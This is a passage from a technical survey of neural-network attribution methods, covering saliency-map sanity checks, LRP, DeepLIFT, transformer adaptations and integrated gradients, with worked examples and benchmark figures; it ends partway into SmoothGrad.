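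"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The model randomisation test replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the maps for the same image before and after. The cascading version starts at the output layer and works down, randomising more of the network at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. The data randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. The test then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. This test used MNIST and Fashion MNIST, with a small convolutional network and a fully connected one.

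Adebayo and colleagues used four similarity measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one using signed scores and the other using absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch for brightness and for how their values vary together. The fourth was the correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each map. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with random masks, and all four measures were close to zero.

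The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, a method covered below that takes gradients at an inner layer. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues report that these two methods' maps did not change in the cascading test, however much of the network was random. They also tried guided backpropagation on a network trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays, and the maps from the trained and fully random networks were virtually indistinguishable. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps did change, but they still marked most of the digit and could pass for a sensible explanation.

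Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. After several steps of randomisation, the bird was still visible in their maps, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, which keeps the input's outline in the map. To confirm this, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors and found that the image's structure dominated the product, especially for images with a plain black background.

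Whether a method passes the randomisation test also depends on how similarity is measured. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* counts Grad-CAM as passing, but on Inception v3 its maps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of guided backpropagation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes that some measures distinguished maps from before and after randomisation even though they look very similar.

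Adebayo and colleagues traced the edge-like maps partly to the convolutional architecture. They analysed a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter across the image, passes the results through a ReLU, and sums them. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. That pattern, and so the derivative, is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so even the plain gradient outlines edges in this network, whatever the filter detects.

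### Dependence on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could have caused the failures. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may do the same. The two maps then match even if the method depends fully on the weights. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which often have one centred object.

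They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the researchers test, so the effect of training on the map has to be measured across tasks. For an image x, they define the effect as

Λ(x) = Σ over t of [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

where S(x; M_t) is the map for a network trained on task t, S(x; M′) is the map for a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original test uses only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones in which a trained and a random network should produce visibly different maps.

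For one of these tasks, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On whole digits, this network's guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network. For another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object that determined its label. They also placed pairs of small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from one group of five classes. A network trained further on these pairs, to 77% accuracy, had positive scores only on the espresso in their example. The same network without the further training, and a random one, had positive scores on both pictures. In all these tasks, guided backpropagation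 did as well as the plain gradient.

Yona and Greenfeld judged these differences by eye from example maps, the kind of evidence that Adebayo and colleagues warned about. But Yona and Greenfeld had designed the tasks so that the correct region was known, and the maps marked that region. This is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The result need not conflict with the reconstruction account, because further training can teach the convolutional layers to filter out baboons, and guided backpropagation would then reconstruct only what is left.

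The outcome can also vary with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that both locate and name objects, and reported that the explanations for one of these networks, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

### Noise and the order of randomisation

Another objection is to ranking methods by their similarity scores. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared these scores with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the 30 regions that each method scored highest in an image with blurred copies and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation found regions that affected the prediction more than those found by the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The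 randomisation test ranked the methods in roughly the reverse order.

Part of the explanation is that SSIM rewards noise. One of its factors is

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two identical maps give 1, while two unrelated maps give about 0.005. A method that returned random numbers would therefore appear extremely sensitive to the model. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues illustrates this, since the average SSIM between a gradient map and a random mask was only 0.0003. Gradients in deep ReLU networks can resemble noise, as the work of Balduzzi and colleagues on shattered gradients showed, so a plain gradient map may score well for that reason alone.

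The other reason is that the test randomises layers from the top down, so the lower layers stay trained for most of it. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases. Binder and colleagues also prove that strong activations in the last trained layer tend to stay influential under random weights. For example, if a unit receives equal numbers of strong and weak activations and the strong ones are ten times as large, their formula gives about a 3% chance that the weak ones contribute more to the unit.

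Residual networks preserve even more, because part of the signal bypasses each block's weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a 34-layer residual network, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have overstated the change in the network's output.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion tests also have problems, since the altered images are unfamiliar to the network and altering them differently would give different scores. But an occlusion test at least examines the trained model that people will use. They accept that a map should depend on the weights, and they recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation had any effect, never to rank two methods that both pass. They also cite a 2018 reply by Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, which found that integrated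 gradients passes the cascading test if the maps keep their signs.

### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, reduces the advantage of noisy methods by averaging each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. It also randomises the network from the bottom up. Under this test, the similarity scores of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad rose considerably, which counts against them, while those of guided backpropagation barely moved. Smoothing only slightly reduced the largest gap between methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on an 18-layer residual network.

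Efficient MPRT does not compare maps with each other at all. It measures the complexity of a map before and after all the weights are random:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

To compute the entropy, the test sorts the map's scores into bins and takes −Σ p·log p, where p is the share of scores in each bin. A map with scores spread over many bins has high entropy. A random network should give a less orderly map, so a faithful method should have a positive test score. For example, an increase in entropy from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a test score of 0.25.

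Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad by this measure, contrary to the original verdict. However, no method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset. In some of them, a map of random numbers ranked above SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or a version of relevance propagation, though by small margins, so the ranking is not a reliable basis for choosing between methods.

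Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give stable results after a tiny disturbance to the input or the model and different results after a severe one. Efficient MPRT had the highest reliability score in nine of 16 comparisons, Smooth MPRT in the other seven, and the original test in none. However, many of the differences were within the variation between runs, and no test scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every method's explanations changed to some degree when the weights were random, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods, including guided backpropagation, pass the yes-or-no version of the test.

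### What a pass and a failure establish

The disagreement over guided backpropagation is partly about how much its maps must differ between a trained and an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues required a substantial change on ordinary images, while Hedström and colleagues accepted any measurable change. The stricter standard seems more useful for debugging a classifier, because a small difference in entropy will not help a user find a fault if the two maps look the same to them.

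A failure therefore means that users can learn little from the map about what the tested model has learned, for the images in the test. The method may still work on another task. The result is most convincing if the maps keep their signs, every layer is randomized, and the images contain several objects, only one of which determines the label.

Passing the test shows much less than failing it. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass with almost perfect similarity scores, but its output would explain nothing. The plain gradient also passes, yet in the BlockMNIST experiment by Shah and colleagues it highlighted a pattern that the networks did not use.

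The randomisation tests can also miss the class insensitivity that Nie and colleagues found, because they compare maps from two networks rather than one network's maps for different classes. A method could pass and still return nearly the same map for "panda" and "busby". Users of guided backpropagation can check for this by computing maps of the same image for two classes.

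## Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT: dividing the output score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT divide an output score among the units of a network, one layer at a time, until they reach the input. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to find how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's prediction. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje presented DeepLIFT in 2017. Both methods measure how much each input contributes to the score, rather than how sensitive the score is to that input. LRP starts with the value of the chosen logit, and DeepLIFT starts with the difference between that value and the logit's value on a baseline input, whereas gradient backpropagation starts with a derivative of 1.

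### Sharing out the score

LRP rests on a principle of conservation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes it as the requirement that the contributions of the neurons in each layer add up to the logit. The quantity that LRP divides is the relevance, R. Suppose unit j adds up contributions z_ji from the units i below it, where each contribution is a weight times an activation, and then adds a bias b_j. Each unit below receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

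R_i = Σ over j of [z_ji / (Σ over i′ of z_ji′ + b_j + ε)] · R_j

The small number ε, for which the epsilon rule is named, has the same sign as the rest of the denominator and prevents division by values close to zero. The examples below omit it. At a ReLU, the relevance passes through unchanged.

In the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the output at (0.2, 0.3) is 0.5. This is the sum of a bias of 1 and the hidden unit's contribution of −0.5, so the bias receives a relevance of 1 and the hidden unit −0.5. The hidden unit's input of 0.5 is the sum of −0.2 from x1, −0.3 from x2 and a bias of 1. Dividing −0.5 in those proportions gives 0.2 to x1, 0.3 to x2 and −1 to the bias. The relevance scores of the two biases cancel, and the inputs get the same scores as under gradient times input.

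At (2, 0.5), the hidden unit outputs 0, so the whole output of 1 comes from the final bias. The epsilon rule gives all the relevance to that bias and (0, 0) to the inputs. The relevance scores still add up to 1, but only if we include the biases.

Bach and colleagues also proposed rules that favour positive contributions. The simplest, the z⁺ rule, ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance among the positive ones. If a unit has contributions of 3, 1 and −1 and a relevance of 3, the epsilon rule divides it into 3, 1 and −1, while the z⁺ rule divides it into 2.25, 0.75 and 0. The more general alpha-beta rule divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1 to keep the total the same. With α = 2 and β = 1, the shares in the example are 4.5, 1.5 and −3.

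The z⁺ rule produces clean maps of what appears to be supporting evidence, but it cannot show that a feature counted against a class. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) found that such features can affect the output, which rose when they removed the pixels with negative scores from a handwritten digit.

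### DeepLIFT and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT explains how far the output for an input differs from the output for a baseline. It runs the network on both and records every unit's value in each run. Its Rescale rule then shares out the difference:

R_i = Σ over j of [(z_ji − z̄_ji) / Σ over i′ of (z_ji′ − z̄_ji′)] · R_j

The bars mark values from the baseline run. Biases take no share, because they are the same in both runs and cancel.

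With a baseline of (0, 0), the running example's output rises from 0 to 1 at (2, 0.5), and DeepLIFT divides this difference of 1 between the inputs. The hidden unit falls from 1 to 0 and has a weight of −1, so it accounts for the whole rise. Its input before the ReLU falls by 2.5, of which x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes 0.5. The scores are therefore 0.8 for x1 and 0.2 for x2, whereas the gradient and the epsilon rule give both inputs zero.

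The scores depend on the baseline. With (0.5, 0) instead, the output rises by only 0.5, and the scores become (0.375, 0.125). For photographs, common baselines are an image of zeros or a blurred copy of the photograph.

### A backward pass with a modified derivative

Ancona and colleagues proved that an ordinary backward pass can compute both the epsilon rule and the Rescale rule if it replaces the derivative of each activation function f with a different rate. The user then multiplies the result by the input, or by the input's difference from the baseline.

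| Method | Rate at an activation function | Multiply by | Rate in the example at (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | x | 0 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | f(z) / z | x | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | x − x̄ | 0.4 |

In the example, z is −1.5 for the input and 1 for the baseline, so DeepLIFT's rate is (0 − 1) / (−1.5 − 1) = 0.4. The weights into and out of the ReLU are all −1, so the modified derivative is 0.4 for each input, and multiplying by (2, 0.5) gives (0.8, 0.2) again. The rate is nonzero even though the ReLU is flat at the input, because it is the ReLU's average slope between the two runs.

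For ReLU, f(z) / z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, which is also the derivative. The epsilon rule therefore gives the same scores as gradient times input in any network whose only activation functions are ReLUs, and it has the same problem with saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states this equivalence only for networks without biases, but the proof by Ancona and colleagues also covers networks with biases, as long as the biases can take a share of the relevance. The condition about biases is instead part of a result about DeepLIFT. If a network has no biases, its activation functions satisfy f(0) = 0 and the baseline is zero, then every unit is zero in the baseline run, and the epsilon rule also gives the same scores as DeepLIFT.

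The reformulation makes the methods easy to implement. Ancona and colleagues needed only a few lines of code to override the derivative of the activation functions in standard software. Later work on LRP also uses automatic differentiation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes relevance for a forecasting model as the input times a modified gradient, in one backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) propagates relevance along the graph of operations that differentiation software builds during the forward pass. The paper's subtitle uses the term "model-agnostic", presumably because the method is meant to work across architectures. The method needs access to the model's internal operations, so it is not model-agnostic in the usual sense.

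Ancona and colleagues also tested how closely the methods agree in practice. They set random groups of pixels or words to zero and measured how well the sum of each group's scores correlated with the change in the output. For each group size, they drew 100 groups per input and averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs from each dataset. DeepLIFT's results were very close to those of integrated gradients, although DeepLIFT needs only one modified backward pass. On the large image classifier Inception v3, however, none of the gradient-based methods was good at predicting even whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output. Ancona and colleagues proved that no method they compared can predict the change correctly for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly.

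### Where the gradient interpretation breaks down

The modified rate, f(z) / z, can differ greatly from the derivative. The sigmoid function returns 0.5 at z = 0, so its modified rate is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, while its derivative is about 0.25 at both points. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave meaningless maps for networks with sigmoid units and suspected that such extreme values caused this. They concluded that the rule is gradient-based only for certain activation functions.

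DeepLIFT handles multiplication poorly. Ancona and colleagues give the example h = ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2). At (3, 2), the output is 2 × 2 = 4. If the backward pass uses the Rescale rule at the ReLUs and the ordinary derivative at the product, each input gets a score of 4, so the scores add up to 8, twice the output. In their experiments, DeepLIFT also diverged from integrated gradients on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network whose gates multiply signals together.

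A more basic objection is that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. A gradient cannot, because it depends only on the function. The 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients made this point with two networks:

A: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

B: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Networks A and B give the same output for every input. If x1 is at least 1, both simplify to ReLU(x1 − 1 − ReLU(x2)), and otherwise both are 0. At (3, 1) both return 1, but with a baseline of (0, 0) DeepLIFT gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B. A subtracts 1 at its last ReLU, which halves the average slope there for both inputs. B subtracts 1 at the first ReLU on the path from x1, which leaves x2 unaffected. DeepLIFT therefore lacks implementation invariance, the property that equivalent models get the same attributions. In ReLU networks, the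 epsilon rule avoids this problem because it equals gradient times input, so it gives (3, −1) for both A and B.

How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. Someone explaining a model's behaviour has no reason to prefer one set of scores over the other. But the difference might be acceptable when the aim is to show how a particular network reaches its output, because A and B reach it by different steps.

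The z⁺ and alpha-beta rules are further from a gradient. They change the steps through the weighted sums as well as the activation functions, so Ancona's formulation does not cover them. Surveys classify LRP and DeepLIFT differently. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes them as using a "discrete gradient" and distinguishes them from methods that send back signals without computing real gradients. Sarpong and Commey instead group the two by their conservation rules, and also list DeepLIFT among the methods that depend on a reference input. Classifying LRP as a whole obscures a difference between its rules, since one can equal gradient times input while another has no such connection.

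### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that the z⁺ rule can produce almost the same map whichever class is being explained. At each layer, a propagation rule acts as a matrix of shares that converts the layer's relevance into the relevance of the layer below. Under the z⁺ rule, every share is zero or positive, so each step averages the relevance from above.

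Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, it is split (0.504, 0.496) after three layers. Starting at the second unit gives (0.496, 0.504), so the starting point, which stands for the class, has almost no effect on the result. Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit instead passes 150% to the unit directly below and −50% to the other, the total is still 1, but the results after three layers are (4.5, −3.5) and (−3.5, 4.5).

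Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the product of infinitely many non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Rescaling the map for display removes the size of that multiple, so the later layers can at most flip the map's sign. Real networks have a finite number of layers, but in simulations the convergence was exponentially fast. It is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones because each filter covers only a small area.

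They tested the theory on 200 images, using VGG-16, a 50-layer residual network and a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They compared maps for the correct class and a random class, and repeated the randomisation test from the previous section. They also replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with random vectors and measured how similar the results became further down. In one example, they used the z⁺ rule on VGG-16 to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph. With both scaled to between 0 and 1, the maps differed by about 0.0004.

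The alpha-beta rule also converged at its usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1. Much larger values prevented convergence but made the maps noisy. The epsilon rule does not converge in these networks because it is equivalent to gradient times input.

DeepLIFT was the only modified method Sixt and colleagues tested that kept the information from later layers. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight can turn one into the other, so the two influence each other. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is strong evidence for their explanation. Their proof does not cover PatternAttribution, which estimates the signal in each layer's input, so they relied on measurements for that method.

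The cat and spaniel comparison uses a single trained network, so it avoids the objections that Binder and colleagues raised to randomisation tests. Its result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know why a classifier chose one class over another. The maps may still have other uses. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that modified backward passes display the input information a network uses rather than score each input's importance, and notes that these methods have helped researchers detect spurious correlations. For example, a map might show that a network responds to a marker on an X-ray, but not which diagnosis the marker supports.

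### Attention and normalisation

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image classifiers, contain operations that the original LRP rules do not cover. An attention layer replaces the vector for each word or image patch with a weighted average of "value" vectors from across the input. It computes the weights by multiplying "query" and "key" vectors and applying a softmax. The epsilon rule divides up a sum with fixed weights, but in attention both the weights and the values depend on the input. LayerNorm poses a similar problem because it subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which also depends on the input.

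Early adaptations covered only part of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, but did not continue to the input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, implementations from 2022 applied LRP rules inside the attention blocks but skipped the MLP blocks, the fully connected layers between them.

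Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) explain precisely what goes wrong with gradients in *LibraGrad*. In a ReLU network, multiplying each input and each bias by its derivative and adding the results gives exactly the output. In the running example at (0.2, 0.3), the inputs contribute 0.5 and the biases −1 and 1, for a total of 0.5. With multiplication, the sum is twice the output. For x1 · x2 at (3, 2), both inputs get 6, which adds up to 12, but the product is 6. With division, the sum is zero. For x1 / x2 at (6, 2), the inputs get 3 and −3, but the quotient is 3. LayerNorm has almost the same effect as division, because multiplying its whole input by a positive number hardly changes its output.

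LibraGrad corrects the backward pass, without changing the model's predictions, by treating some quantities as constants and halving the derivative for both factors in some products. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, makes similar changes but keeps the path through the attention weights. In 2025, Jafari and colleagues adapted LRP to score components inside language models and called the method relevance patching, or RelP. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules for AttnLRP and RelP, and RelP's rules match LibraGrad's.

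| Operation | LibraGrad and RelP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Treat the standard deviation as constant | Same |
| GELU and SiLU activations, which multiply a value by a gate | Treat the gate as constant | Same |
| Product of two branches | Halve the derivative on each branch | Same |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constant | Halve the derivatives at the query–key and weight–value products; keep the softmax derivative |

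Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad by hiding parts of images, starting with the highest-scored, and measuring how far a classifier's performance fell. They used a vision transformer called ViT-B and 1,000 images from each of four datasets. Higher results are better, and hiding parts in random order gave an average of 26.9. LibraGrad raised the result for gradient times input only from 37.0 to 38.1, and on a dataset of X-rays it lowered the result from 25.5 to 21.6. AttnLRP reached 40.6, and displaying the attention weights reached 43.1.

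LibraGrad helped FullGrad+ much more, raising its score from 48.1 to 62.8, the best in this comparison. FullGrad+ adds up gradient times input over every layer and includes the biases. The correction is therefore most useful with a method that draws on the inner layers. It does not by itself make scores at the input faithful, and the X-ray result contradicts Mehri and colleagues' claim that it universally improves gradient methods.

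### Current results on language models

Arora and colleagues compared these methods in September 2026 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of a task and a language model. The benchmark scores a model's internal components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, so it is only indirect evidence about maps of the input. For each method, they kept the components it ranked highest and replaced the values of the others with those from a second input that calls for a different answer. They then measured how much of the model's original preference for the right answer remained. The score, CPR, is the area under the curve as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%.

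| Method | Backward passes per example | Average CPR on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.46 |
| RelP | 1 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 1 | 2.06 |

A random order scores about 0.25. The score can exceed 1 because replacing some components can make the preference for the right answer stronger than it is in the intact model. The score also depends mostly on large sets of components, so it is a weak measure of whether a method can find a small set that produces most of that preference.

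AttnLRP matched integrated gradients with a tenth of the backward passes, and the comparison with RelP suggests that much of its advantage comes from the path through the attention weights. Conserving relevance does not explain the advantage, since Arora and colleagues broke conservation by restoring the ordinary derivative on that path in RelP, and the score rose to 0.85. When they combined AttnLRP's rules for the attention products with a softmax rule that conserves relevance, the score was only 0.56.

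The researchers who ran this comparison also developed Matryoshka Attribution, which beat AttnLRP on all 12 combinations in the test data, by an average of 0.74. It learns its scores over 500 training steps. At each step, it picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the rest and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. It needs a set of paired examples for each task and returns one ranking for the whole task, so it cannot replace LRP or DeepLIFT for explaining a single prediction.

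## Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over many inputs

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad compute ordinary gradients at many inputs and average them, without changing the model or the backward pass. Integrated gradients averages along a path from a baseline to the input, to measure how much each feature contributed to the output. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input to reduce speckle in the saliency map.

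### The path integral

A feature that acts through a saturated unit has no gradient at the input, but it usually has one somewhere between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore proposed moving in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and collecting the gradients on the way. The score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

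where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average derivative along the line, so the score is the change in the feature multiplied by the average rate at which the output responds to it.

In the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the line from (0, 0) to (2, 0.5) consists of the points (2α, 0.5α). The sum of the two inputs, 2.5α, stays below 1 for the first 40 per cent of the path. The gradient is (1, 1) on that stretch and (0, 0) afterwards, so each partial derivative averages 0.4 over the path. The scores are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for x1 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for x2. They add up to the output of 1 and match DeepLIFT's scores.

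For a real network, the software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ over k = 1 to m of ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Each point takes one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total to within 5% of its correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to check the total and add points if it is too far from the correct value. In the running example, the correct total is 1, and 20 points give 0.875, 50 give 0.95, and 100 give 0.975.

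In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and the gradient is the same all the way along the line from zero to the input. Averaging gradients along that line therefore makes no difference, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero equals gradient times input. Wang and colleagues credit this result to Hesse and colleagues.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment to compare attribution methods, but could not think of one that would distinguish a bad method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the data. They instead listed properties that attributions should have and used these to choose their method.

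The first axiom is sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom when saturation makes the gradient zero at the input. A companion axiom requires a zero score for any feature the function does not depend on.

Unlike DeepLIFT, integrated gradients satisfies the second axiom, implementation invariance, because it uses only true gradients. Networks A and B from the previous section compute the same function. On the path from (0, 0) to (3, 1), that function is flat for the first half and has gradient (1, −1) for the second, so both networks get the attributions (1.5, −0.5).

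Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′). The proof is short. Let h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σ over i of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores, so the two are equal. This normally holds for a ReLU network despite its corners, where the gradient is undefined, because the output is continuous and the line crosses the corners only at isolated points.

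Completeness implies sensitivity. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the factor x_i − x′_i is zero for every other feature, so the differing feature's score must equal the whole difference in output.

The proof also works for curved paths, so completeness alone does not determine which path to use. Suppose the path in the running example first raises x1 from 0 to 2 and then raises x2. The output reaches its cap before x2 moves, so the scores are (1, 0). In the opposite order, they are (0.5, 0.5). Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives symmetric features equal scores when the two have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline.

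An average over several paths can also meet all these requirements. Averaging the two orders above gives (0.75, 0.25), which are the Shapley values covered in a later section. The axioms give no basis for choosing between (0.75, 0.25) and (0.8, 0.2), and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that such preferences are somewhat subjective. They prefer the straight line partly because it takes much less computation.

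The method has also helped researchers find faults in networks. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours had identical scores. They then found that the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contributed identically. This is good evidence because they could confirm the fault in the architecture itself. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, they found from the scores that the name "charles" acted as a trigger for yes-or-no answers.

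### Choosing a baseline

The baseline determines what the scores add up to and can change them completely. With a baseline of (2, 0), the running example already returns 1 before x2 changes, so both features get zero. With (0, 0.5), the scores are (0.5, 0), and x2 gets zero because its value is the same in the input and the baseline, whatever its role in the function.

For the same reason, black pixels get no score against a black baseline, just as they get none when a map is multiplied by the image. Zero is also a doubtful baseline for tabular data because, as Wang and colleagues note, it often has a specific meaning. For example, a value of zero cigarettes a day means that the patient doesn't smoke, not that the value is missing.

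Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero score and carries no signal. For photographs, they chose a black image because it contains no objects. For text, they set every word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, to zero. No real word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an embedding of zero can represent a word with no importance. The baseline must also carry no signal because an image with recognizable content can still have a near-zero score. For example, someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions against this baseline would partly reflect the microscope and the alteration.

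Expected gradients averages over many baselines, such as images drawn from the training data:

EG_i = average over x′ and α of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))

For each sample, the software draws one baseline and one random α between 0 and 1, so it does not have to compute a full path for every baseline. A black pixel can now get a score, because many baselines are lighter at that position. If the running example uses (0, 0) and (0, 0.5) equally often, the scores are (0.65, 0.1). They add up to 0.75, so they explain the difference between the prediction (1) and the average prediction for the baselines (0.25).

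A user may instead want to know why the model chose one class over another. *GANMEX* (2020) builds baselines for this question with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images. These baselines beat both zero baselines and expected gradients in a version of the remove-and-retrain test described below.

### Other paths

Several later methods change the path, mostly to reduce noise. Wang and colleagues describe the main ones.

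Blur integrated gradients starts with a completely blurred copy of the image, in which every pixel has the average colour, and gradually sharpens it. The user does not have to choose a baseline, and a black object usually differs in colour from this starting image.

Along the path from the baseline to the input, the model's output often rises steeply at first and then hardly changes, but individual pixels can still have large derivatives on the flat part. If one pixel contributes 0.3 there and another −0.3, the total is unaffected, but both pixels show up in the map. Guided integrated gradients and Split integrated gradients both address this problem. Guided integrated gradients tries to change pixels while they have little effect on the output. At each step, it moves only the pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives, for example the lowest 10%, to their values in the input.

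Split integrated gradients stops integrating once the output has made a chosen share of its total rise. With a share of 90%, it stops at α = 0.36 in the running example and gives attributions of (0.72, 0.18). These sum to 0.9 rather than the full rise of 1, so the method does not satisfy completeness.

Two other methods use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to change the prediction. Boundary-based integrated gradients uses the nearest adversarial example as its baseline. Adversarial gradient integration follows the gradient of another class until it reaches an adversarial example, and collects gradients along the way. Both show what separates the input from one that gets a different prediction. But adversarial alterations are often too small to see, so these baselines resemble the altered microscope image that Sundararajan and colleagues warned against. Wang and colleagues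 conclude that visual noise persists despite all these variants.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues attributed speckle to derivatives that fluctuate sharply between images that look the same to a person. SmoothGrad averages out the fluctuations:

SG = (1/n) · Σ over k = 1 to n of ∇f(x + ε_k)

Here ∇f is the input gradient, and each ε_k is noise drawn separately for every feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

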